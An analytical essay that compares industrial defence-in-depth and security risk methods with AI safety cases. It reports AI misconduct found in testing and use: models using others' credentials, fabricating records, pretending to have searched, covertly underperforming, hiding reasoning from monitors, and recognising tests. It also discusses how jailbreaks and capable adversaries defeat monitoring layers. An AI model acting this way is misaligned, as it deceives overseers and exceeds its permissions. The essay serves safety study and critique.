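OpenAI runs fixed tests, observes models in training and real use, and has AI agents use large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that these auditing agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. These discoveries show that the search finds some important faults, but not what fraction it finds. GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed, which is a reason to check the auditing agents as well.

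Observing real use is the closest equivalent to testing a Volkswagen's emissions on the road. But it happens after release, so it may come too late to prevent the first serious failure.

### Tests built from real use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI researchers tried to get similar evidence before release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They then counted various kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those after release.

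The method was good at avoiding recognition as an evaluation. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from each group of traditional tests as evaluations. It gave that label to only 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones, so it could hardly tell simulated conversations from real ones.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time in the categories that allowed a comparison, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so 54% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better on the main preregistered measure than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it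 had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, which better engineering might remove.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they read files, run programs and contact other services. Letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to imitate the systems' responses. When they gave the imitator the original conversation, the code and other records, a model asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still detect differences.

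In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same approach with a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, because outside evaluators usually can't see private conversations. Their predictions were typically within about a factor of three or four of the real rates, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected to agents' work than for the others.

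A more serious limitation is that tests can miss rare failures. With 100,000 conversations, Sheahan and Carroll had a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of replies. At that rate, a service that produced 100 million replies a day would have about 3,000 failures daily, yet a test of this size would find none about one time in 20. Ordinary conversations also contain few emergencies in which a backup has to work. Evaluators can write an emergency into the conversation, but the invented details may reveal that it is a test.

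Anthropic has also started building tests from real internal transcripts. In its 2026 Risk Report, the company says that its ways of measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic therefore intends to keep parallel lines of argument rather than rely on realistic tests alone.

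### Looking inside the model

An engineer who doubts a valve test can take the valve apart. The nearest equivalent for a model is to examine the internal patterns of activity that produce its answers. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising artificial situations, suppressed them, and repeated some of the tests. Misbehaviour increased in some cases, which supports the suspicion that the model's awareness of being tested had improved its original scores. Unlike behavioural testing, this method gives at least a rough idea of how far the scores depend on that awareness, although researchers can suppress only the patterns they have found.

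Researchers can test how well such methods detect faults by planting a fault and seeing whether somebody else finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not.

A later exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), was less encouraging. One team trained some models to underperform deliberately, and another tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Methods that used the models' internals looked more promising than behavioural tests, but weren't dependable either. Further training on a correct example brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove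 that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

Reading a model's written reasoning is easier than interpreting its internals, but this source of evidence is getting weaker. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are eroding, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on their work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For the best model tested before it, the equivalent was problems that would take a student about 6 minutes.

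Planting faults is the best available way to estimate C, and plant owners could check their technicians the same way. But the estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones. A tendency that emerges by accident in training, as Astra's underperformance apparently did, may leave different traces from one that researchers planted, and nobody yet knows whether it would be easier or harder to find.

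## What changes when an adversary is trying to defeat the backup?

An attacker can plant a fault to make sure that a backup fails. Rust affects a relief valve regardless of when the valve will be needed, but someone who wants the vessel to burst can wait until the valve is out of service, or cause an accident that the valve was never designed to stop.

Suppose a backup is out for maintenance one day in every hundred and otherwise works perfectly. Its PFD is 0.01 if demands come at random, but an attacker who knows the maintenance schedule will attack on maintenance days, so the backup will fail every time.

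### Why random failure rates don't carry over

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes several ways the usual methods go wrong, one of which involves patient attackers. An attacker who strikes only on days when success is at least 90% likely will succeed at least 90% of the time, however good the defences are on an average day.

An attacker may also guess how the defenders rank possible attacks. If they protect against the ones they think most likely, he can choose one from the middle of their list that is less well guarded but still feasible, and his choice then makes their ranking wrong.

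Even a secret analysis can mislead if the attacker does research first. In an example from Brown and Cox, the attacker can choose attack A, which has a 30% chance of working, or attack B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can cut the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or cut them to 200,000 whichever attack is used.

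| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Expected lives saved by guarding against B only | Expected lives saved by guarding against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B would work | 540,000 | 576,000 |

The defender estimates that A has a 30% chance of working and B a 60% chance. An attacker who can't find out in advance whether either would work picks B, so the defender should concentrate on B. If the attacker can find out whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that he finds it wouldn't and switches to A. Spreading the defence is then better, even though the defender's estimates haven't changed.

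Brown and Cox want analysts to model what an attacker might learn and, where they can't, to choose the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case.

### A wall only buys time

Security engineers who protect nuclear material credit passive barriers differently from process engineers because they assume an intelligent opponent. They expect a capable intruder to get through a wall eventually, so they credit the wall with the time this takes. Madsen (1978), in *The Role of Barriers in a Physical Protection System*, warned that well-equipped and determined intruders could get through traditional barriers surprisingly quickly.

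The delay counts only after somebody has detected the intruder. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, calls this the principle of timely detection. The guards must respond in less time than the intruder still needs after the first alarm. The "critical detection point" is the last place on a route where an alarm leaves the guards enough time, so an alarm beyond it will probably bring them too late.

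Sandia's method for calculating the odds is called EASI, for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, presented it as something an analyst could run on a programmable pocket calculator. The analyst:

1. divides the intruder's route into tasks, such as climbing a fence or breaking through a door, and estimates how long each takes and how much that varies
2. estimates, for each place with a sensor or a guard, the chance that the intruder is detected there and that the alarm reaches the response force
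3. adds up the time the intruder would still need from that place
4. calculates the chance that the guards arrive first
5. multiplies this by the chance that the first alarm comes from that place, and adds up the results for the whole route

For the fourth step, EASI uses the bell curve:

chance that guards arrive in time = Φ((time left − response time) / combined standard deviation)

Suppose an intruder needs eight minutes to cut through a vault wall and two more to take what is inside, while the guards need six minutes to arrive (these figures are invented). The alarm detects the intruder 90% of the time and, when it does, always alerts the guards. The combined standard deviation of the intruder's and guards' times is two minutes throughout.

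| Arrangement | Time left after the alarm | Chance of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on the outside of the wall | 10 minutes | 88% |
| Alarm in the room behind the wall | 2 minutes | 2% |
| Alarm in the room, wall twice as thick | 2 minutes | 2% |
| Alarm in the room, contents in a safe that takes 8 minutes to open | 10 minutes | 88% |

If an intruder reaches the alarm only after breaching the eight-minute wall, the wall gets no credit, even though it holds for as long as it was designed to. A sixteen-minute wall would get none either. Placing the same delay after the alarm restores its full value.

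An exercise in Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011) follows the same logic with more steps. An intruder needs a little over five minutes to get from the outer wall to the target and sabotage it, and most of the good sensors are near the end of the route.

| Change, added to those above it | Chance of interruption |
|---|---|
| Original design, guards arrive in 146 seconds | 54% |
| Guards arrive in 90 seconds | 88% |
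| Two more minutes of delay at the target | 99% |
| Vibration sensor on the inner fence | 99% |

The two extra minutes move the critical detection point inwards, so even an alarm at the last door leaves enough time to respond. By then the intruder has passed several good sensors and is very unlikely to have avoided them all, which is why the new sensor makes no visible difference.

Interruption only means that the guards arrive in time. They still have to stop the intruder, and Aragon says their chance of doing so is very difficult to measure.

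EASI also calculates one route at a time. If the chance of interruption is 95% on one route, 90% on another and 40% on a third, the average is 75%, but an intruder who knows the site will take the third. Aragon therefore asks for timely detection on every path. A sensor on a fence detects only people who cross that fence, but delay close to the target slows everyone who gets that far, which is a good reason to put it there.

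Designing for the most capable intruder is expensive. Sandia National Laboratories' *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (2013) argues that analysts credit barriers with only worst-case delay times, which are often unrealistic, and that many sites can't afford the protection these times would require. It proposes estimating a range of delay times instead. That would describe a typical intruder more accurately, but the site would still have to decide how skilled an intruder it wants to stop.

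### Malware in the safety system

In 2017, attackers broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and reached its safety instrumented system, which shuts the plant down in an emergency, like the automatic trip on the distillation column. They installed malware now known as Triton. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, they designed it to stop the safety system from protecting the plant while everything appeared to be working normally. The US government charged an employee of a Russian defence research institute over the attack. Those charges are allegations, but the government has also publicly attributed the malware to the institute.

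The attack failed because the malware had bugs. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports that the bugs caused an anomaly, which several of the safety controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. Investigators found the malware while looking into the shutdown. The Department of Justice counts two emergency shutdowns, and the plant was shut for several days, according to CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*.

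The controllers' fail-safe design deserves some of the credit, because they stopped the plant when something was wrong with them. But a safety case couldn't have relied on the attackers making mistakes. If the malware had worked, the plant would have had a latent failure that somebody had put there and wanted to keep hidden. An attacker who controls the device might also be able to make it pass its test, as Volkswagen's software did for its cars in emissions tests.

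The attackers also kept learning, which mechanical faults such as rust can't do. The FBI reports that after the August attack, the attackers got back into a file server to collect information on how the plant had responded.

The FBI advises plants to isolate their safety systems from other networks and to control physical access to them. It also recommends an alarm that sounds whenever a safety controller is in the mode that allows reprogramming. These measures make an attack harder, but the safety function still depends on a computer.

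### Safeguards a hacker can't reach

Engineers can also look for accidents that only computers stand in the way of, and add something that isn't a computer. Marszal (2016), in *Security process hazard analysis review*, describes a procedure that starts from the hazard study a plant already has. Marszal runs Kenexis, the firm whose course supplied the distillation-column example. For each accident in the study, the analyst:

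1. asks whether someone who had taken over the plant's computers could start it
2. asks the same about disabling each safeguard
3. moves on to the next accident if the answer is no for the cause or for any one safeguard
4. otherwise looks at how bad the accident would be, and either adds a safeguard that can't be hacked or sets a security level that the computers must meet

An operator responding to an alarm fails this test, because an attacker could silence the alarm and freeze the display on its last normal reading. A spring-loaded relief valve passes because it has no connection to a computer. Marszal and McGlone (2019) say in *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* that people sometimes call these reviews "spring studies" because they check that a plant has enough springs.

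An adversary can make a passive backup worth more. By LOPA's standard values, the distillation column could meet its target with either a relief valve and a trip or two independent trips. Suppose that once in 1,000 years (an invented figure) an attacker takes over all the computers and tries to burst the column.

| Safeguards | Burst columns per year from random faults | Burst columns per year including attacks |
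|---|---|---|
| Relief valve and trip | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Two trips | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The attacker defeats both trips at once, while the valve still works 99 times in 100. This makes the second design about 50 times more dangerous than the first, although the two looked equally safe when no attacker was considered.

The valve is protected because it has no programmable part, and not every passive device has that advantage. A gravity-fed tank is no help if an attacker controls the computer that opens its valves. An active device can also be safe from hackers. Marszal describes a reactor that an attacker could overheat by cutting off its supply of cooling hydrogen. No relief valve or other self-contained mechanical device would prevent this, and a stronger vessel wouldn't help because the temperature has no upper limit. His solution is a second temperature sensor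 wired to a simple electrical relay, which needs power and a signal but has no software to attack. The relay shuts a valve when the signal gets too high.

The alternative is to secure the computers better. If the overheated reactor might kill one person, Marszal's example requires the second of four security levels, which he considers reasonably achievable. If a toxic cloud could kill several people outside the plant, the requirement rises to the fourth level, which most plants couldn't meet without difficult changes that would cost much more than the relay.

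Marszal and McGlone claim that in a plant designed this way, an attacker at an operator's station with full access and training could shut the plant down but couldn't physically damage it. This claim is probably too strong. The review covers only accidents that the original hazard study identified, and such studies tend to consider faults one at a time. An attacker can cause several faults together, which might exceed what a relief valve can handle. An insider could also tamper with the valve by hand. And the review stops at the first safeguard that can't be hacked, even if LOPA would require two layers against a random fault.

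The basic idea has nevertheless reached the industry's standards. The International Society of Automation (ISA) reports that the main standard for safety instrumented systems now requires a security risk assessment, and that ISA's own procedure includes looking for accidents where the cause and every barrier are "hackable".

### Putting attacks into the layer calculation

The review gives a yes-or-no answer for each device. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) instead produces a number by adding attacks to the LOPA calculation. Ordinary LOPA treats the system that runs a plant and the system that shuts it down as independent. But in many plants a data link connects them, so an attacker who takes over one can reach the other.

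Tantawy and colleagues applied their method to a simulated chemical reactor with real control equipment, where the accident was an overflow. They assumed that a direct attack has a 3.3% chance of succeeding against the control system and a 0.3% chance against the safety system. If the two systems were not linked, an attacker would have about a 0.01% chance of defeating both. With the link and their assumptions about it, the chance is about 0.23%, or 23 times as high.

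The method then gives the highest PFD that the safety system's hardware may have:

PFD ≤ (1 − 148.7a − 7.6b(1 − a)) / (117(1 − a) − 7.6b(1 − a))

Here a is the chance that a direct attack on the safety system succeeds, and b is the chance that an attacker who already controls the control system gets from there into the safety system. The other numbers come from this reactor's LOPA and from the assumed attacks on its control system.

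Without attacks, the safety system has to cut the risk by a factor of 113. With a = 0.3% and b = 4.26%, Tantawy and colleagues get a factor of about 500. Keeping b the same and varying a in the formula gives the following.

| Chance of a successful direct attack (a) | Required risk reduction |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 220 |
| 0.2% | About 310 |
| 0.3% | About 500 |
| 0.4% | About 1,400 |
| 0.5% | No value is high enough |

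At 0.5%, attacks alone would cause more overflows than the target allows, even if the hardware never broke down. Better valves and sensors therefore can't make up for weak security, which is useful to know even if all the figures are wrong.

The table also illustrates the main objection to the method, which is that an ordinary safety system and an impossible one differ by only two-tenths of a percentage point in a number nobody knows how to measure. Tantawy and colleagues acknowledge that there are agreed data on how often equipment fails, but not on how often attacks succeed. They based their figures on their own attempts to break into the system and on a public database of software weaknesses. They concede that nobody can accurately estimate how often outsiders will attack over the internet, and suggest checking how much the result changes with different guesses.

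Wyss, a risk analyst at Sandia, thinks the difficulty is more fundamental than missing data. *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)* (2022) explains that the probability of an attack depends on whether somebody wants the outcome, has the means, accepts the risk and can't find a better target. Any of these could change suddenly. Better defences at one plant might deter an attacker or send him to another plant, and a calculation with a fixed attack probability can't represent either effect. Wyss quotes Norman Rasmussen, a pioneer of nuclear risk assessment, who said in 1976 that he didn't believe its methods could quantify security risks.

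Wyss would instead rank attacks by difficulty and potential harm, then address the easy, very harmful ones first. Difficulty depends mostly on the target, so it changes more slowly than an attacker's intentions, and the defender can increase it. But a plant's owner can't use the ranking to decide when to stop adding protection, because there is no frequency goal to compare it with. Wyss accepts that analysts can always put a number on their beliefs, and that attack probabilities based on current intelligence are useful for short-term decisions.

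The objection seems right for a safety case that has to hold for decades. A designer could reasonably use Cyber LOPA to compare a plant with and without the data link, but shouldn't use a guess of 0.3% to justify removing a relief valve.

### Many weak layers against a strong attacker

The same disagreement has reached AI safety, where the adversary might be a criminal, a state or an AI system trying to get around its own safeguards. Some critics argue that defence in depth is a poor guide in such cases. A capable attacker can probe every layer and aim at the weakest point in each, so above some level of skill, extra layers add very little to the effort an attack takes. However many ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs a company installs, they won't stop a state that knows of flaws nobody else has discovered. On this view, one very strong layer is better than many weak ones. Extra layers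 also make the system harder to understand and give the attacker more to exploit.

A related criticism applies to comparisons with nuclear engineering, including Dung and Mai's study of whether alignment techniques fail under the same conditions. An intelligent adversary can make failures coincide even if they would almost never do so by accident, so a low correlation in ordinary use would give little assurance against an attack.

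A simple calculation with invented figures supports the critics. Suppose 99% of attackers are ordinary and each layer independently stops 90% of them, while the other 1% can get through any layer of this kind.

| Defences | Share of attackers who get through |
|---|---|
| Three ordinary layers | 1.1% |
| Six ordinary layers | 1.0% |
| Three ordinary layers and one that also stops half of the strong attackers | 0.5% |

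Doubling the number of ordinary layers adds almost no protection, because nearly everyone who gets past the first three is a strong attacker. The 1% plays the same role as the shared faults in Littlewood and Rushby's formula.

Proponents of layering reply that a layer can be useful without stopping anyone. It can slow an attacker down, use up his resources and give the defenders another chance to notice him. If each layer has a 20% chance of revealing an attack, five layers reveal 67% of attacks and ten reveal 89%. This reply is stronger than it may look, because the attacker has to avoid detection at every layer.

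*A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024), from the American research organisation CNA, partly supports both sides. In its mathematical model of attacks on computer networks, intrusions end very quickly unless the attackers are several orders of magnitude better at hiding than the defenders are at finding them. But each extra detection tool adds less than the one before, and the decline is steep enough that CNA suggests improving existing tools instead of adding more of equal quality. These results show what follows from the model's assumptions, not how real attackers have fared.

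The defenders' reply also depends on conditions much like those for a vault wall. Someone has to respond to the alarm before the attacker has finished. The chances of detection must be reasonably independent, since an attacker who knows how to hide from one monitor may be able to hide from ten similar ones. The attacker must also be unable to practise unobserved on a copy of the system until he finds a way through.

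The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The critics accept that layers with different weaknesses are worth having, even if each has only a small chance of stopping an attack. Their main concern is how to spend a limited budget. They would prefer a single strong safeguard, or a simple safety argument that others can check step by step, but they admit that these are hard to find and that even a convincing argument may contain a mistake. A chemical plant can often buy a strong safeguard ready-made, such as a relief valve. AI developers don't yet have an equivalent, so they rely on imperfect layers for now. A developer with five monitors and nobody to answer their alarms at night should hire someone to do that before buying a sixth monitor.

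## Which backups do safety arguments for AI rely on, and do they earn the credit?

AI developers have begun to publish arguments that their models are safe enough to use, and many of the backups they name are slow, such as banning an account, fixing a weakness or withdrawing a model. The most useful example for studying how to credit such backups is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). It considers a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that its safeguards keep the added risk below a chosen threshold.

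Some of these safeguards act at once. Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers) block the ones it doesn't refuse. The others take longer:

- The developer bans users who keep making suspicious requests, and checks identities so that they can't easily open new accounts.
- It pays people who report jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around the safeguards.
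- Every 24 hours it retrains the model and the classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks.

### Measuring safeguards in hours

The developer measures all of this by the time an attacker would lose:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that a novice might need answered.
2. A red team, people paid to attack the system, tries to get the answers. The developer records how many each person gets and how long it takes.
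3. The developer adds time for safeguards it tests separately, such as bans.
4. It combines the results into a curve showing how long an attacker needs to get any given number of answers.
5. An "uplift model" converts that time into risk.

The developer doesn't ban anyone during the main test, because banned testers would spend their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. It tells testers when they would have been banned and adds the time it takes to get a new account, which a second red team has measured.

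Suppose a tester works for 40 hours and would have been banned 12 times, and a new account takes 10 hours to get (the figures are invented). The developer credits the safeguards with 160 hours, 120 of them from bans. If criminals start selling verified accounts that take an hour to buy, the total falls to 52 hours. Clymer and colleagues say the developer needs to measure the time it takes to get an account only once for a given set of identity checks. That seems optimistic, because the black market can change while the checks stay the same.

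The method does handle one kind of dependence well. Bans happen only when a person or system notices suspicious requests, so a jailbreak that fools the classifiers may also prevent the ban. An analyst who multiplied the failure rates of classifiers and bans would miss this. In Clymer and colleagues' test, a tester who avoids suspicion loses no time to bans, so the developer gets no credit for bans that wouldn't have happened.

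### From hours to risk

The uplift model multiplies three quantities: the number of attempts a year, the average chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does. Safeguards change the second. If an attacker gets r answers at a rate of Q a day without safeguards, and evading the safeguards takes an extra E(r) days, then

chance of success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days

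The attacker makes the same progress but makes it later, and some attackers give up first.

Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can use two a day, so the work takes 30 days. Evading the safeguards adds 45 days. There are five attempts a year, and anyone who gets all the answers has a 2% chance of succeeding. These figures are also invented.

| | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Successful attacks |
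|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 30 | 40% | 1 in 25 years |
| Safeguards | 75 | 5% | 1 in 200 years |
| Safeguards, more patient attackers | 75 | 15% | 1 in 67 years |

The developer then subtracts the attacks that would have succeeded without any AI assistant.

The safeguards earn credit for the time they add, as a vault wall does. The red team can measure that time but not how long a real attacker would persist, and the last row shows how much depends on that persistence. Clymer and colleagues would estimate it by surveying experts. They call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than no model.

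### One month to respond

Safeguards can become less effective after release because far more people are then looking for jailbreaks. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, a simple method that unlocks the answer to almost any question. Clymer and colleagues simulate its appearance by starting attempts on random days, removing all protection on a chosen day, and letting each attacker continue from the point they had reached. In their example, the risk passes the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The response earns credit because the developer has promised to correct such a problem within one month, if necessary by restricting access to the model.

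It is right to compare the time required with the time available, but the two periods may start at different moments. The promised month runs from when the developer identifies the rising risk, whereas the three months run from when the jailbreak appears. If the jailbreak circulates unnoticed for ten weeks, a month-long response ends after the three months are over. According to a footnote, however, the month includes the time needed to notice, so the developer would have to specify when the month starts. Clymer and colleagues also want the red team to keep working after release, search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, which should shorten the delay in noticing.

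Both periods are illustrative, since the month is an "arbitrary stand-in" and the three months come from example settings in the simulation. Some of the simulation's assumptions also look favourable to the developer. One is that a new jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, though an attacker who knows that jailbreaks appear from time to time could wait for one. Another is that attackers gain nothing from asking more than a fixed number of questions a day. But an attacker who asked everything on the first day and saved the answers would lose nothing when the developer fixed the weakness. This assumption is safer for projects in which each question depends on the result of the previous step.

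Clymer and colleagues exclude attacks that take only a few days, because the developer probably couldn't update its safeguards quickly enough. They leave such attacks as an open problem.

Their safety case also depends on the model behaving in tests as it does in real use. One reason they gave for expecting this was that models in 2025 didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That reason is weaker now that models recognise so many of their tests.

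### Eleven months without a filter

A real company can miss a failed safeguard for longer than three months. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop its Claude models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers didn't run on contractors' chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The company disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report.

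Contractors are presumably less likely than anonymous customers to want such a weapon, and an unfiltered chat isn't an attack. But this was a latent failure of a fast, active safeguard. It involved no jailbreak and lasted almost four times as long as the three months in Clymer and colleagues' example. A red team using ordinary customer accounts could have reported excellent results the whole time. The gap would have been easier to find with a simple proof test, such as using every route to the model to send a harmless request that the classifier should block.

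*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a cybersecurity blog, notes that the discovery also led Anthropic to retroactively revise an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons. So for some months, the published rating was based on more protection than existed.

### What Anthropic's risk reports count on

Anthropic also publishes arguments about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. The first covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in the summer of 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic had concluded the risk was very low but not negligible.

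Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) starts its sabotage argument with claims about the model before turning to what surrounds it. The first claim is about what Anthropic would expect before testing, given its experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a model that is subtly or coherently misaligned. The second is about the alignment assessment, in which researchers look for dangerous goals. Anthropic adds a third claim in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, that the model couldn't have undermined that assessment.

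If these claims are true, the model won't attempt serious sabotage, so they belong to the first level of defence in depth. They also share a weakness, because a model that conceals its aims could pass the assessment, and Anthropic could then count its record as good experience when judging its successor. The third claim therefore most needs separate evidence.

Anthropic's February report also covers monitoring, reporting, incident response, and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could use to run it). A reviewer could test whether Anthropic credits the monitoring by using a version of the NRC's "focused" assessment, which would mean removing the monitoring from the argument and checking whether the rating still holds. If it doesn't, Anthropic is relying on the monitoring and needs evidence for the whole system.

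That evidence can be narrower than it appears. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red team had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. Suppose monitoring works only if the system records an action, flags it, shows it to a person and gets a response in time. If each step works 95% of the time and the steps fail independently, the whole chain works about 81% of the time, but a test of one step would suggest 95%. Such a test can miss failures like the one in the contractor chats, because a classifier can't block a conversation it never receives, however well it scores.

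In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A reader can't tell from those words whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold, or how much worse it would be if monitoring failed. Clymer and colleagues' figures are less reliable than they look, but a critic can change one and see how the result changes.

Outsiders can check some of this, because Anthropic gave METR unredacted versions of both sabotage reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence on Opus 4.6 generally clear but thought some places needed more analysis. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of that report and recommends its review of the earlier one, which Anthropic originally supplied. The public has to rely on such reviews because the published reports omit details that Anthropic considers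 dangerous or commercially sensitive.

Publication has value even when the contents are embarrassing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi calls some of the August disclosures alarming but is slightly reassured, partly because Anthropic didn't have to reveal them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an "inability" case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help with a serious attack, and so credits no safeguards. Once a model has the dangerous ability, the developer needs a case based on mitigations. An inability case resembles inherent safety, but it lasts only until a more capable model arrives, and it depends on the tests having brought out everything the model could do.

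OpenAI has shown that a company will sometimes accept the delay that a slow response requires. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI found its Astra model extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. Safety testers later told the company that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but it released the model anyway.

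Rodriguez also points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may have good reasons to want that freedom, but it makes the requirements harder to credit. A rival's release doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer, so the protection could disappear while the need for it stayed the same. A safety argument that relies on the framework has to account for the chance that OpenAI will relax it.

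### Seven backups compared

The next two tables apply the conditions for credit to the backups that AI developers and their critics mention most. The entries are judgements. The first table covers timing, independence and verifiability.

| Backup | When it takes effect | What could defeat it along with the first layer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | From the start | A user or web search that supplies the missing knowledge | Test the model with its other safeguards off |
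| Isolation and limits on outgoing data | From the start | Stolen credentials or a wrongly configured network | Attack the boundary and measure the limit |
| Review of logs afterwards | Hours to months later | Missing logs, or a reviewing model with the same blind spots | Plant known incidents and count how many reviewers find |
| Account bans | After repeated suspicious requests | A jailbreak that also avoids suspicion | Time how long a banned tester takes to return |
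| Patches | A day or more after discovery | A jailbreak that nobody notices | Try variations on the jailbreak |
| Withdrawing the model | When the company decides and acts | Commercial pressure, or copies elsewhere | Hold a drill |
| Society's own defences | After months or years of preparation | Many attacks at once | Run an exercise for one specific threat |

How effective each one is depends on what has gone wrong.

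| Backup | Misuse | Accident | Model with hidden aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Promising for specialist knowledge, poor for general skills | Little help | Little help |
| Isolation and limits on outgoing data | Protects the weights, but not against harmful answers | Strong if live systems are out of reach | Strong if the model can't alter the limits |
| Review of logs afterwards | Can stop slow attacks | Prevents repeats | Weak if the model can disguise its actions |
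| Account bans | Useful against slow novices | None | None |
| Patches | Useful against slow novices | Prevent repeats | Doubtful, since the model may learn to hide the behaviour |
| Withdrawing the model | Strong if attackers still need it | Stops further damage | Strong until copies exist elsewhere |
| Society's own defences | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage if the attack is slow enough |

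Filtering training data comes closest to a passive safeguard. A jailbreak can't extract a fact that the model never learned, and no one has to remember to switch the filter on for each customer after training. But Clymer and colleagues consider its effectiveness an open question, because dangerous knowledge often has legitimate uses. Developers can also try to erase knowledge after training, which is cheaper, but researchers have found ways around current methods. Filtering also does little to prevent accidents like the deletion of PocketOS's database, where the agent needed only ordinary knowledge of how to delete a storage volume.

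Isolation and log review can be worth much more together than separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's weights take up two terabytes and the network lets out only 20 gigabytes a day, so a thief needs 100 days to copy them. If someone reviews the logs every week and has a 20% chance of noticing the theft each time, 14 reviews catch it about 96% of the time. If the limit is 200 gigabytes a day, the theft takes ten days, and the single review during that time catches it 20% of the time. A method that hides the copying from one review may hide it from all 14. But the limit gives a weak, slow backup several chances, so the backup can earn credit that it wouldn't deserve by itself. The limit doesn't protect a password or a short set of instructions, which could be sent in under a second.

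Log review, like proof testing, has a coverage problem. After security incidents involving its models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and identified three incidents. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which models and period those runs covered, whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no other incidents, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. The answers would help anyone deciding how much credit to give the review. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but this rate includes only the incidents found. If the reviewers would notice only half of all incidents, the true number is more likely to be about six than three.

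Clymer and colleagues' argument relies mostly on withdrawing the model, because the developer can still do this when nobody can repair the safeguards. Withdrawal works only while the developer controls every copy, so it offers no protection if anyone can download the model's weights, and little if the weights have been stolen. It also can't take back answers users have already received. If the model had hidden aims, the developer would have to withdraw it before it copied itself elsewhere or influenced the training of its successor.

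### Society as the last backup

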